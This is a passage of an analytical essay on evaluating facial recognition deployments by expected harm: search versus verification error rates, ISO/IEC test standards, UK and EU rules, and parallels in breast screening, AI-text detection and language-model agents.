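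Critics disagree about the remedy. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework" (Biometric Update, *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*). His criticism supports outside checks, which the government's planned watchdog might provide. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US campaign group, considers the technology too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Better review would not answer that objection, which is partly about surveillance.

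The evidence supports corroboration more than visual review as a safeguard against wrongful arrests. Even specialists make many mistakes with lookalikes, and those mistakes are most likely when the search results don't include the right person.

### Predicting whether the person is enrolled

If a system could recognise that the person being searched for is not enrolled, it could return an empty list instead of showing candidates to a reviewer. Pangelinan and colleagues tested one way to do this, an agreement rule that treats the person as enrolled only if ten versions of a model all rank the same candidate first.

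The idea is that a person's own photo should come first whichever version runs the search, while a stranger's closest lookalike depends on that version's quirks. In a gallery of 12,500 people with two photos each, the ten versions' top matches for a good probe included an average of 1.0 different people when the person was enrolled and 4.4 when they were not. At 14 by 14 pixels, the averages were 3.3 and 5.4, so the rule misses many enrolled people at that size.

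Using fewer versions makes the rule less strict. With probes of 18 by 18 pixels, two versions agreed on one person in 93% of searches for enrolled people, but also in 28% of searches for people who were not enrolled. With ten versions, the figures were 84% and 3.5%. A police force might accept more wrong leads in a murder case than in a shoplifting case, and could use fewer versions for the murder.

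Again, the number of remaining leads that are wrong depends on whom the police search for. The next table applies the results for ten versions to two invented mixes of searches. It includes only leads that point to strangers in searches for people who are not enrolled.

| Probe | Wrong leads if half of the people are enrolled | Wrong leads if a fifth are enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check, any photo | 50% | 80% |
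| Original photo | 6% | 20% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 4% | 14% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 5% | 16% |

The rule removes most of the wrong leads, but if few of the people searched for are enrolled, up to one in five of the remaining leads is still wrong. An officer who knew that the system had checked for enrolment might also trust those leads more.

An earlier method from the same group needs only one model and uses the ranks of the top candidate's other photos. If a man has four photos in the gallery and only one ranks near the top, the resemblance may be an accident of that photo. The method does not work for people who have only one photo in the gallery.

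Neither method has been tested on a gallery as large as those police search. The largest gallery in the agreement study held about 52,000 photos, while the search that led police to Robert Williams covered 49 million. Within the range tested, a larger gallery made the rule slightly better at rejecting people who were not enrolled, because the versions had more lookalikes to choose from and so were less likely to agree on one. Pangelinan and colleagues leave open whether this continues in a gallery of millions.

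## Evaluating a deployment instead of a model

Robert Williams's wrongful arrest depended on a database, an examiner and a lineup as well as the algorithm, so a test of the algorithm alone would have covered little of what led to it. Evaluating a deployment means testing, or at least describing, these other parts too, and then estimating how many people the whole system is likely to harm.

### Three types of test

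The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 (2021) divides performance tests of biometric systems into three types. In a technology evaluation, testers run algorithms on stored images. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up of the real application. In an operational evaluation, testers measure a system in real use, on the people it is meant for. The table condenses a comparison from the edition published by BIS, India's national standards body.

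| | Technology | Scenario | Operational |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What testers hold fixed | The images | The surroundings and people's behaviour, as far as possible | Very little |
| Can they repeat the result? | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Do they know who is who? | Yes, apart from labelling errors | Yes, apart from recording errors | Only with special arrangements |
| What the test shows best | Which algorithm is more accurate | How whole systems compare | How one system performs in one place |

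NIST's tests are technology evaluations. Every algorithm gets the same images, so any difference in the results comes from the algorithms. But the tests use existing images instead of live people, so they can't show whether a border gate's camera leaves tall travellers' heads out of the frame, or whether a rejected traveller gets through on the second try.

Scenario evaluations, which test systems on volunteers, can show how the camera affects results. Grother and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cook and colleagues photographed 525 volunteers with several devices. Photos of the same person looked markedly different from one device to the next, so a camera could create a gap between groups that the algorithm alone would not have. But because each system in a scenario evaluation takes its own photos, it is harder to tell whether a better result comes from the camera, the algorithm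 or luck.

The Metropolitan Police's operational data from its 2026 deployments covers millions of real passers-by, but it cannot show how many wanted people the cameras missed. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) describes a way round this. A force puts some of its own officers or staff on a separate watchlist, sends them past the cameras and counts how often the system recognises them.

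A test can also fall between the types. The National Physical Laboratory classed its Corsight test as a technology evaluation because it ran the software on stored video, but the video came from real police deployments. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 93% of enrolled volunteers at Piccadilly Circus and 84% on one of the Oxford Street days, a statistically significant difference. The range between groups defined by sex and ethnicity was slightly smaller (86% to 94%) and not statistically significant. Place and day therefore mattered at least as much for misses as sex and ethnicity did, so a police force's results from one street may not hold on another.

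Even an operational evaluation under this standard measures only errors and speed. ISO/IEC leave cost-benefit analysis, safety, privacy law and public acceptance to other kinds of test. A system can therefore pass all three types of evaluation without anyone examining how a false match affects the person matched.

### Testing for differences between groups

Part 10 of the standard, added in October 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers differences in performance between demographic groups. It requires testers to write a plan that names the groups, the type of error, the size of difference they want to detect and the number of people they need. This makes it harder to run many comparisons and report only the interesting ones.

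Part 10 also covers the trade-off between control and realism. Testers can be fairly sure what caused a difference between groups in a tightly controlled test, whereas an operational test makes them fairly sure that the difference exists in real use, but its cause may be the lighting or the time of day. The standard ranks neither kind of test above the other, but it requires testers to report every way the test departs from the intended use, since each departure could change the size of the difference.

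Testers should also avoid guessing people's groups from their photos. A lens that distorts a face could change both the guess and the similarity score, making accuracy appear to depend on group when it does not. In live police search, the cameras scan passers-by who have not stated their ethnicity, so a force cannot calculate its false alert rate by group from its own video without guessing. It needs volunteers who describe themselves, or a separate survey of the crowd.

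Part 10 allows testers to express a gap as a difference or a ratio. They can report false positive rates of 0.2% and 2% as 1.8 percentage points apart, which sounds small, or as differing by a factor of ten, which sounds large. Neither figure measures how many people are affected.

The standard also sets no limit on the gap; ISO/IEC leave that to regulators and buyers. In 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any biometric application. They suggested that a future limit might take into account the actual consequences, which depend strongly on the application.

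### What an evaluation should state

Grother and colleagues proposed seven things that any report on demographic differences should describe:

- the purpose of the system
- the stage at which the difference arises, such as the camera or the comparison
- the type of error
- any difference in how long the system takes or how hard it is to use
- the threshold, whether it is fixed, and the target false positive rate
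- the group with more errors
- the consequences of an error and how people can put it right

The stage at which an error occurs is easy to forget, but it determines how to fix the error. If a camera crops tall people's faces, a better algorithm won't help much.

However, the list omits most of what separates search from verification: who is in the gallery, how many people it holds, how many searches the operator runs, and how many of the people searched for are enrolled. It specifies "the relevant metric", although elsewhere Grother and colleagues insist on both error rates for each group at the threshold in use. It also leaves out human review, which they excluded from their study.

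The next table fills these gaps for an invented case in which a benefits office compares each new applicant's photo with the photos of existing claimants to catch people who claim twice under different names.

| What to state | On the 2019 list? | The benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Yes | To find duplicate claims |
| Action after a match | Partly | The first payment waits while staff investigate |
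| People compared | No | New applicants with existing claimants |
| Gallery size and make-up | No | 400,000 people, half from group A and half from group B |
| Photo quality | Partly | Phone selfies compared with photos up to ten years old |
| Threshold | Yes | One value for everybody, which only the head of the office may change |
| Search volume | No | 1,000 applicants a day from each group, of whom 1 in 1,000 already has a claim |
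| Both error rates, by group | Partly | FPIR of 0.2% for A and 2% for B, and FNIR of 5% for both |
| Human review | No | An investigator compares the photos and the two files |
| Remedy | Yes | The applicant can supply other proof of identity, and the average delay is ten days |

Some of the missing entries are standard practice among testers. The BIS edition of 19795-1 requires a report on a search system to give the number of enrolled references and both error rates. The report must also describe how closely the volunteers resemble the people the system is meant for, and how much time passed between their photos. The ISO/IEC contents list for Part 10 includes clauses on the target application, threshold management policy and exception handling. Operators still have to supply the rest, which is mostly information that no laboratory has, such as how many searches they will run and what their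 staff will do with a match.

### Expected harm

With these facts, anyone can estimate how much harm a system will do to each group. For a search system and a group *g*,

*H<sub>g</sub>* = *V<sub>g</sub>* × [(1 − *m<sub>g</sub>*) × FPIR<sub>*g*</sub> × *C*<sub>FP</sub> + *m<sub>g</sub>* × FNIR<sub>*g*</sub> × *C*<sub>FN</sub>]

where *V* is the number of searches, *m* is the share of them for people who are enrolled, and *C*<sub>FP</sub> and *C*<sub>FN</sub> are the costs of a false positive and a miss. Each error enters as the product of how often it can arise, how often it then does arise, and how bad it is. For verification, *V* is the number of checks, *m* is the share of people who are who they claim to be, and FMR and FNMR replace FPIR and FNIR.

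At the benefits office, 999 of the 1,000 daily applicants from each group are honest. The cost of a false positive is ten days' delay, so the first term for group B is

1,000 × 0.999 × 0.02 × 10 days ≈ 200 days

| Each day | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest applicants flagged | 2 | 20 |
| Duplicate claimants flagged | About 1 | About 1 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 32% | 4.5% |
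| Delay for honest applicants | 20 days | 200 days |

The system flags about 22 honest people and two frauds a day, and 91% of the delay falls on group B. If applications arrive at this rate every day, about 220 honest people are waiting at any time, 200 of them from group B. One flag in three is correct for group A, and one in 22 for group B. The two groups commit fraud equally often, but an investigator who sees far more people from group B under suspicion could easily conclude that group B commits more.

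The second term gives 0.05 missed frauds a day for each group. Reporting this figure separately is better than adding it to the delays, because the loss falls on public funds rather than the groups.

The same model would do almost none of this harm in verification. Suppose claimants also log in to their accounts with it, at the same threshold. If the software makes separate comparisons, and false matches occur only within groups, the search rates imply an FMR of one in 100 million for group A and one in 10 million for group B. If one random stranger a day tried to get into an account belonging to someone in group B, the system would admit one every 10 million days. The tenfold gap would remain, but nobody would notice it. People would notice false rejections. At an FNMR of 5%, about 50 genuine claimants from each group would have to try again or use a password.

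The expression can also be used to compare a better model with a better procedure. Replacing the model with one that has an FPIR of 0.2% for both groups would cut the total delay from 220 days to 40. With the original model, if the investigator cleared half of the honest applicants within a day, the average delay would fall to 5.5 days and the total to about 121, though group B would still bear ten times as much as group A. The office could also pay applicants while it investigates them, an option that testing only the model would not reveal. No honest applicant would then wait, but the office would pay frauds about 20 days of benefit for each day's intake, some of which it might recover.

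The expression assigns harm to the group of the person searched for. In a retrospective police search, a false match affects people in the gallery, so the evaluator has to count errors by their group. The expression also counts only one harmed person per error, but every false positive harms two people if the office also suspends the existing claimant's payments.

### Who sets the costs

Some conclusions do not depend on the costs. Group B suffers ten times as much delay as group A whatever a day's delay is worth, provided it is worth the same to both. (If people in group B have smaller savings, the real gap is larger.)

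The choice of threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a higher threshold would halve the false positives but double the misses, from 5% to 10%, and that each missed fraud costs the office £10,000. The office would miss one more fraud every ten days, so the change would cost it an average of £1,000 a day. Each day, the change would also spare honest applicants a total of 110 days of delay. It is worthwhile if a day's delay costs an applicant more than about £9. Someone who can't pay the rent would put the figure much higher, but an office that counts only losses to its own budget would put it at zero and keep the lower threshold.

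It therefore matters who chooses the numbers. In British live search, the College of Policing lets the senior officer responsible for the deployment decide how many false alerts are acceptable, and that officer also answers for the results. The officer knows the operation best, but has an interest in finding wanted people and is unlikely to be stopped by mistake. A regulator, or a panel that includes people from the groups most often flagged, would have different interests. There is no correct weight to give a day's delay, but whoever decides can publish the figure they used, so that others can substitute their own and see whether the decision changes.

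A single total can also let small savings for thousands of people outweigh a grave harm to one. Few people would accept a wrongful arrest because it spared a million travellers two seconds each at the border. For harms of that kind, a fixed limit on the risk to any group is a better safeguard than a weight in the total.

The standard also deprecates common single scores for accuracy, such as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. A tester who wants an overall figure must derive it from the real use, including the consequences of errors, and must explain the method.

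### Rules that depend on the task

Some legislators already treat verification and search differently. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines biometric verification as a one-to-one comparison. It defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
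| --- | --- |
| Verification solely to confirm a claimed identity | Outside the high-risk category for biometrics |
| Live police search in public places | Banned, except for purposes such as finding abduction victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Retrospective police search | High-risk, and generally needs approval from a court or an independent authority within 48 hours |

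Police need approval for retrospective searches, except to make the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This exception covers much of what detectives use these searches for, including the kind of search that led to Williams.

The ban on live search has applied since February 2025. The obligations for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these. Once they apply, a public body will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. The assessment is close to a deployment evaluation, but it does not expressly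 require error rates for each group.

A duplicate check doesn't fit these definitions well. It compares one person with many, so it isn't verification. It may not be remote identification either, because the applicant takes some active part by handing over a photo. The benefits office might still fall under the Act, since a separate high-risk category covers systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. In that case, the Act would apply because of the decision the system supports, regardless of how many comparisons it makes.

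British police have no comparable statute. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, notes that no primary legislation deals specifically with police face recognition, and that forces follow the College of Policing's guidance on procedure. Biometric Update reports that, without a legal standard, forces differ in how they ensure that their systems perform well.

The college's limit of one false alert per 1,000 people, which it bases on operational experience, applies only to live search. The benefits office would exceed that limit by a factor of two for group A and 20 for group B. The college has therefore set a numerical guideline for passers-by, who may lose five minutes to a false alert, but not for applicants, who may wait ten days for money.

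The college also warns forces against trying to catch as many listed people as possible, because this could produce more false alerts than officers can handle. It says the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people the cameras scan and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the watchlist. That is misleading for software that compares each face with each watchlist entry separately, because doubling either number doubles the false alerts. A force that relied on the guidance could lengthen its watchlist without expecting many more false alerts.

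The law may soon be stricter. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a requirement for independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, a statutory code of practice, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It is not yet clear what the tests will cover. The same announcement describes the new algorithm for retrospective search as "without bias", but the Idemia results showed that this claim about a model holds only within a range of thresholds. If such a claim is enough to meet the requirement, a force could comply and then choose a threshold at which the groups' error rates differ.

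William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and how national standards will emerge. He had also seen differences in practice between forces that use live search. When he published the statement on 17 November 2026, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

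### Whether verification deserves an exemption

The AI Act exempts verification because, according to its preamble, verification is likely to have a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with remote identification, which may process many people's faces without their involvement. This is convincing as an argument about surveillance, since a phone that checks its owner's face does not track anybody through a city.

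The argument that remote identification is more harmful than verification is weaker when it is about errors. Remote identification can harm people when it works well, because it lets the authorities follow them, while verification mostly harms people by failing, and the size of that harm depends on what they lose. A false alert from a live camera often delays a passer-by for a few minutes, but Pa Edrissa Manjang lost four and a half months of work at Uber Eats after a dispute that began with a one-to-one check.

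The exemption therefore in effect treats false rejections as minor, which they usually are. It would be pointless to make every phone manufacturer document its face unlock as if it were a police system. If a law treated all verification as high-risk, most of the regulatory effort would go toward errors that users can get around by entering a passcode.

Other parts of the Act may also cover the serious cases. Its high-risk list includes systems that companies use to make decisions about terminating work relationships, which could apply to a face check that leads to a courier's suspension. But this depends on how courts interpret "intended to be used", because a supplier could argue that its software only confirms identities and that a different system decides whether to suspend someone.

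A better test for the exemption would be what happens after a rejection. The error is minor if the person can immediately prove their identity another way and the failure doesn't go on their record. If they lose pay, medicine or the right to travel, the operator should have to publish the error rates for each group and the number of people who never get through.

### The case for benchmarks

A benchmark such as NIST's is free for buyers. Developers submit their algorithms, NIST runs them all on the same images, and anybody can read the results. A small-town police force could never test so many algorithms itself, but it can use NIST's tables to reject the worst ones in an afternoon.

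Benchmarks also influence what developers build. Grother and colleagues say that developers who enter NIST's tests have mainly wanted to reduce false negatives overall. NIST planned to change its reports to push developers towards equal false positive rates across groups too. No single police force or benefits office has that influence over the industry.

There is also a logical argument for benchmarks. The expression for expected harm multiplies every error rate by a positive number, so a model with lower error rates than another for every group and both types of error does less harm, whatever the search volume and however harmful each error is. A buyer who can find such a model can choose it without knowing how much harm a day's delay causes.

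The argument fails when each model is better for some people. Suppose the benefits office can replace its model with one that has a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.5% for both groups.

| Applicants a day | Honest people flagged by the current model | Honest people flagged by the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 from A and 1,000 from B | 22 | 10 |
| 1,900 from A and 100 from B | 6 | 10 |

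The replacement is fairer in both offices. It is also better overall in the first, but it flags more people in the second. Benchmark results can't determine which model is right for the second office, because that depends on who applies there and how much the office values sharing the burden equally.

A benchmark ranking must also hold for the operator's own photos and gallery. NIST says the relative importance of its two kinds of demographic result is "highly application dependent". Grother and colleagues advise owners to measure their own algorithm on their own images, perhaps with a laboratory's help. An operator needs results for the one algorithm it uses, and Grother and colleagues refuse to average results across algorithms, which they compare to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

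Benchmarks are the right tool for shortlisting models, but they are a poor substitute for the last step, in which the operator chooses a threshold and a procedure.

### Objections to testing each deployment

One objection to testing each deployment is the cost. If every police force or council had to recruit hundreds of volunteers and film them in the street, as the British testers did, most would never test anything.

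Evaluating a deployment doesn't always require new test data, because testers can reuse existing data, as the National Physical Laboratory did for Corsight. The operator also already has much of the other information needed, such as the gallery size, the number of searches and what staff do after a match. A benefits office could estimate its expected harm on one page. A full test with volunteers makes sense when an error can lead to an arrest, but would be excessive for a gym.

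Small samples are a more serious problem. The standard's rule of thumb, the Rule of 30, is that a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. That takes about 15,000 independent non-mated searches at an FPIR of 0.2%, and about 1,500 at 2%. A volunteer test that divides a few hundred people into six groups will often produce far fewer than 30 errors, as the Corsight test did with seven false alerts.

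Real use can supply the data on false positives that the test lacks. The benefits office will wrongly flag 30 people from group B within two days and 30 from group A in about 15 days, and it only has to record how each investigation ends. It can't count misses this way, because nobody investigates a fraud that the system did not flag. At 0.05 misses a day for each group, 30 misses would take 600 days to occur, and the office would not know about any of them. A small test is far more efficient for measuring misses. With an FNIR of 5%, the office would need about 600 searches per group to produce 30 misses, using second photos of people it knows are in the gallery.

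Another way to get more errors to count is to test with an oversized gallery and scale the results down, as the National Physical Laboratory does. This works only if false positives rise in proportion to gallery size, and it does little to increase the number of different volunteers.

An evaluation of a deployment can go out of date, because a police force may lengthen its watchlist, move its cameras or lower its threshold the week after the test. Benchmarks have the same problem: a NIST result also stops describing a system when the operator changes the threshold, and the operator is less likely to notice because the result never covered the deployment.

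An evaluation that states its conditions is easier to keep up to date. If the benefits office's gallery doubles and the software makes separate comparisons, the office can estimate without a new test that about 44 honest people will be flagged each day instead of 22. It can also decide in advance which changes do require a new test, such as a new version of the algorithm, a lower threshold or a different source of photos.

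The hardest objection to answer is that the results of a deployment test are difficult to trust. Such a test involves more choices than a benchmark, and the operator usually makes them. It can choose flattering photos, use a short watchlist or give little weight to other people's time. NIST, by contrast, has no stake in how a particular police force scores. An outside laboratory can deal with part of this problem, but only if the operator gives it the settings that staff use. As long as an operator can keep its threshold secret, as UK police chiefs and the Home Office did for the national database, outsiders cannot check whether any test, in a laboratory or on the street, reflects the system in use.

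## Whether the lesson holds for other AI systems

Four features of face recognition explain why a test of verification is a poor guide to the harm a model does in search:

1. One model output serves several tasks. The same feature vectors can unlock a door or search a custody database.
2. Chances of error multiply within a task. A border gate compares a traveller's face once, while a watchlist camera may compare each face thousands of times.
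3. The share of true cases differs. Nearly everybody at a border gate is who they claim to be, but almost nobody in a football crowd is on the list of banned fans.
4. Different actions follow an error. A false match may delay a passer-by for five minutes or lead to somebody's arrest.

People are tempted to apply a test result from one task to another because the tasks share the same output. Other AI systems may have only some of these features.

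### Breast cancer screening

Software that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) scores how likely each one is to show cancer, and the same wrong score has different effects depending on how the software is used. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), a study of the UK's NHS programme, lists several uses, including replacing one of the two people who read each mammogram, supporting their decisions, and triage. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another use, in which two radiologists read the mammogram as usual and the software adds a third opinion.

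| Use of the score | A woman with cancer scores too low | A healthy woman scores too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third reader | Two radiologists can still spot the cancer | A meeting of radiologists discusses an extra case |
| Triage | One radiologist reads the mammogram instead of two | Two radiologists read it instead of one |
| Replacing one reader | Only one person is left to spot the cancer | If the other reader disagrees, an arbitrator decides |
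| Deciding alone | She goes home with an undetected cancer | She returns for tests she does not need |

The best evidence is for triage combined with decision support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced reading work by 44%.

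| | AI-supported | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers (those that appear between screenings) per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers is not. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and the researchers had agreed to tolerate a rise of up to 20%. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers than the usual method, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never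 have caused harm, and these results don't show which.

The trial supports using the software to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram, but not using it without a radiologist, because at least one read every image. Its results also can't separate the benefit of triage from that of the marks on the images.

If the software alone decided whom to recall, many more healthy women could be called back for tests. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* (2026) covers 129,385 Norwegian screenings, with 947 cancers found at screening or in the interval after it, and treats the top 5% of scores as high risk. By a rough calculation, recalling everyone in that top 5% would bring back at least 5,500 women without cancer, or 43 per 1,000 screened, even if every cancer were in that group. The Swedish trial recalled about 15 per 1,000. A stricter cut-off would recall fewer healthy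 women but could miss more cancers. When the score is used for triage, the same 5% cut-off only adds some reading time.

Results from tests of the software on its own are also harder to transfer to other settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, puts the average AUC at about 0.89, with an expected range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. (AUC is the chance that the software scores a random mammogram with cancer higher than a random one without.) According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI beat radiologists in studies where they read a prepared set of images, but only matched them in comparisons with past readings of consecutive screening patients.

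Mammography is thus like face recognition in that one score serves several uses, which lead to different actions. But mammography has no gallery, so each screening gives a woman one chance of a false recall, and her risk adds up only over years of screening. The NHS invites women every three years between 50 and 70, or about seven times. At the Swedish specificity, a healthy woman who attended every time would have about a 10% chance of at least one false recall (1 − 0.985<sup>7</sup>), if the results were independent. The share of women with cancer also stays the same however a screening programme uses the score. It would be much higher in a clinic for women who have already found a lump, so a high score there would more often be right.

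### One suspicious essay or every essay

Software that detects AI-written text is closer to face recognition because a teacher can run it on one essay that looks suspicious, or a university can run it on every essay it receives.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on applications to a US master's programme. Each applicant submitted at least five essays. Essays from 2022 or earlier were almost certainly written before applicants used ChatGPT, so any flag on them is a false positive. The next table compares the measured rate per applicant with the rate predicted from the 2022 rates per essay, using the search formula for five essays.

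| Verdicts counted as a flag | False positives per essay | Predicted per applicant | Measured per applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.6% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 2.8% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

The formula works well here, though the measured rates are slightly lower than predicted. This would happen if some people's style repeatedly set off the detector.

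Suppose 10,000 honest students each write 20 essays in a year. Under one policy, teachers check a single suspicious essay from each of 100 of these students. Under another, the university checks every essay.

| False positives per essay | Honest students flagged, 100 suspicious essays | Honest students flagged, all 200,000 essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 200 |
| 0.3% | 0.3 | 580 |
| 1.6% | 1.6 | 2,760 |

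These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster, as false matches do, some students get several flags, and a disciplinary panel may treat three flags with the same cause as three separate pieces of evidence.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions choose an AI-writing detector by first capping the false positive rate they will accept, and call a cap of 0.5% stringent. That cap applies to each text, so if students submit 20 essays a year, it would allow nearly 10% of honest students to be wrongly accused at least once. Keeping the yearly risk per student at 0.5% would require a rate of 0.025% per essay. To be reasonably sure that a detector meets that rate, a tester would need to run it on about 12,000 independent human-written essays without a single flag, far more than the 1,992 passages Jabarian and Imas used.

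Some of AI-text detectors' low error rates also depend on using a separate threshold for each type of text. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Separate thresholds can hide differences between types of text, as they can between demographic groups, though Pangram also did well at fixed thresholds.

When true cases are common, a system that checks everyone can still be wrong about few of the people it flags. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of the 2025 applicants. If its false positive rate per applicant was still about 0.8%, the average before ChatGPT, only three or four of the roughly 560 flagged applicants in every 1,000 were innocent. But at a university where only 1% of essays were AI-written, a detector that caught 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.3% would be wrong about one flagged essay in four. If a teacher used the same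 detector only on suspicious essays, and half of those were AI-written, about one flag in 300 would be wrong.

The choice of AI-text detector can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human-written passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, but Originality.ai flagged 19, including 10% of the fiction. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that false positive rates for the same academic texts by non-native English writers ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector.

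Older findings that AI-text detectors wrongly flag non-native writers may no longer apply to the leading products. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones.

Whether a flag is an error can depend on the institution's rules. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found no false positives among 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When they asked a language model to improve the prose of those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are correct if a university bans all AI help, but they are errors if it allows AI editing, because the writers followed the rules. The detectors caught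 fewer than 4% of AI-written texts that had been run through software designed to evade detection, so students who use such software mostly escape.

The consequences differ too. A student questioned by a teacher can show earlier drafts, but a rejected applicant may never learn the reason. The master's programme did not use a detector, but its admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. Their guesses had an AUC of only 0.70, so some honest applicants probably lost marks. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends that institutions agree on rules for using detectors instead of leaving the decision to each instructor. These rules should cover how many essays the institution checks and what it does with flagged essays.

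### Language models and long tasks

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can answer a single question or act as an agent, which carries out a task in many steps by using other software. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong and the steps are independent, then

P(at least one error in *n* steps) = 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The search formula also applies to AI agents, with steps in place of gallery entries. An agent with a 1% error rate per step would make at least one error in 63% of tasks with 100 steps.

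The formula can fail when errors are not independent. Suppose the agent misreads 1% of its instructions, gets every step wrong when it does, and makes no other errors. The average number of errors per task is still one, but only 1% of tasks contain any. Real tasks probably fall between this case and fully independent errors.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how errors cluster. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into families of four similar ones. Most people find the questions easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The table shows the results for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

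| Requirement | If every try were independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right on one try | – | 97.8% |
| Right on four tries at one question | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| Right on four tries at each of four similar questions | 70% | 92.4% |

The model fails a few questions nearly every time and the rest almost never, so its errors on repeated tries are almost entirely dependent. The formula therefore fails badly for repeats of one question. It works fairly well across similar questions, where the model's errors are close to independent. Raising the 97.5% for one question to the fourth power gives 90.4%, not far below the measured 92.4%. Other models were less consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of questions correctly on one try, but got all 16 tries right in only 63% of families.

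Asking the same question again therefore does little to protect against this kind of error, just as a second attempt at a border gate doesn't help a traveller with an outdated passport photo. A second model may not help much either. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while few failed the other three versions.

The researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. They also tested single answers instead of agents. An agent can notice and fix a mistake, which the formula leaves out, or build on it for hours. Kelly and colleagues cite Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who found that agents' consistency had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

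### A user who checks and an agent that acts

When a model does not know something, it can guess or decline to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test. The test's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was close behind at 8%.

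Guessing and accuracy can change separately. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92%, with only a modest gain in accuracy.

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 4% and the other 51%. Suppose also that a user who checks the answers catches 90% of the wrong ones, while an agent acts on every answer it gets.

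| | Model that rarely guesses | Model that often guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 102 |
| Declined or partly correct | 192 | 98 |
| Errors that get past the user | About 1 | About 10 |
| Wrong actions by the agent | 8 | 102 |

The models would rank equally on accuracy alone, but the difference between them is nine errors and some checking time for the user, and 94 wrong actions for the agent's operator.

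The agent's errors may also harm different people. A wrong answer often harms the user who believes it. If an agent sends invoices, its mistakes harm customers who never chose to use it and may not know it exists, much like people in a police gallery.

How bad it is to decline also depends on the use. Artificial Analysis calculates an overall score by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, with no penalty for declining. That suits an agent that can stop and ask before making a payment, but it suits a medical helpline less well because a caller who gets no answer may also come to harm. Like the expected-harm expression, the score depends on how much weight somebody gives each error.
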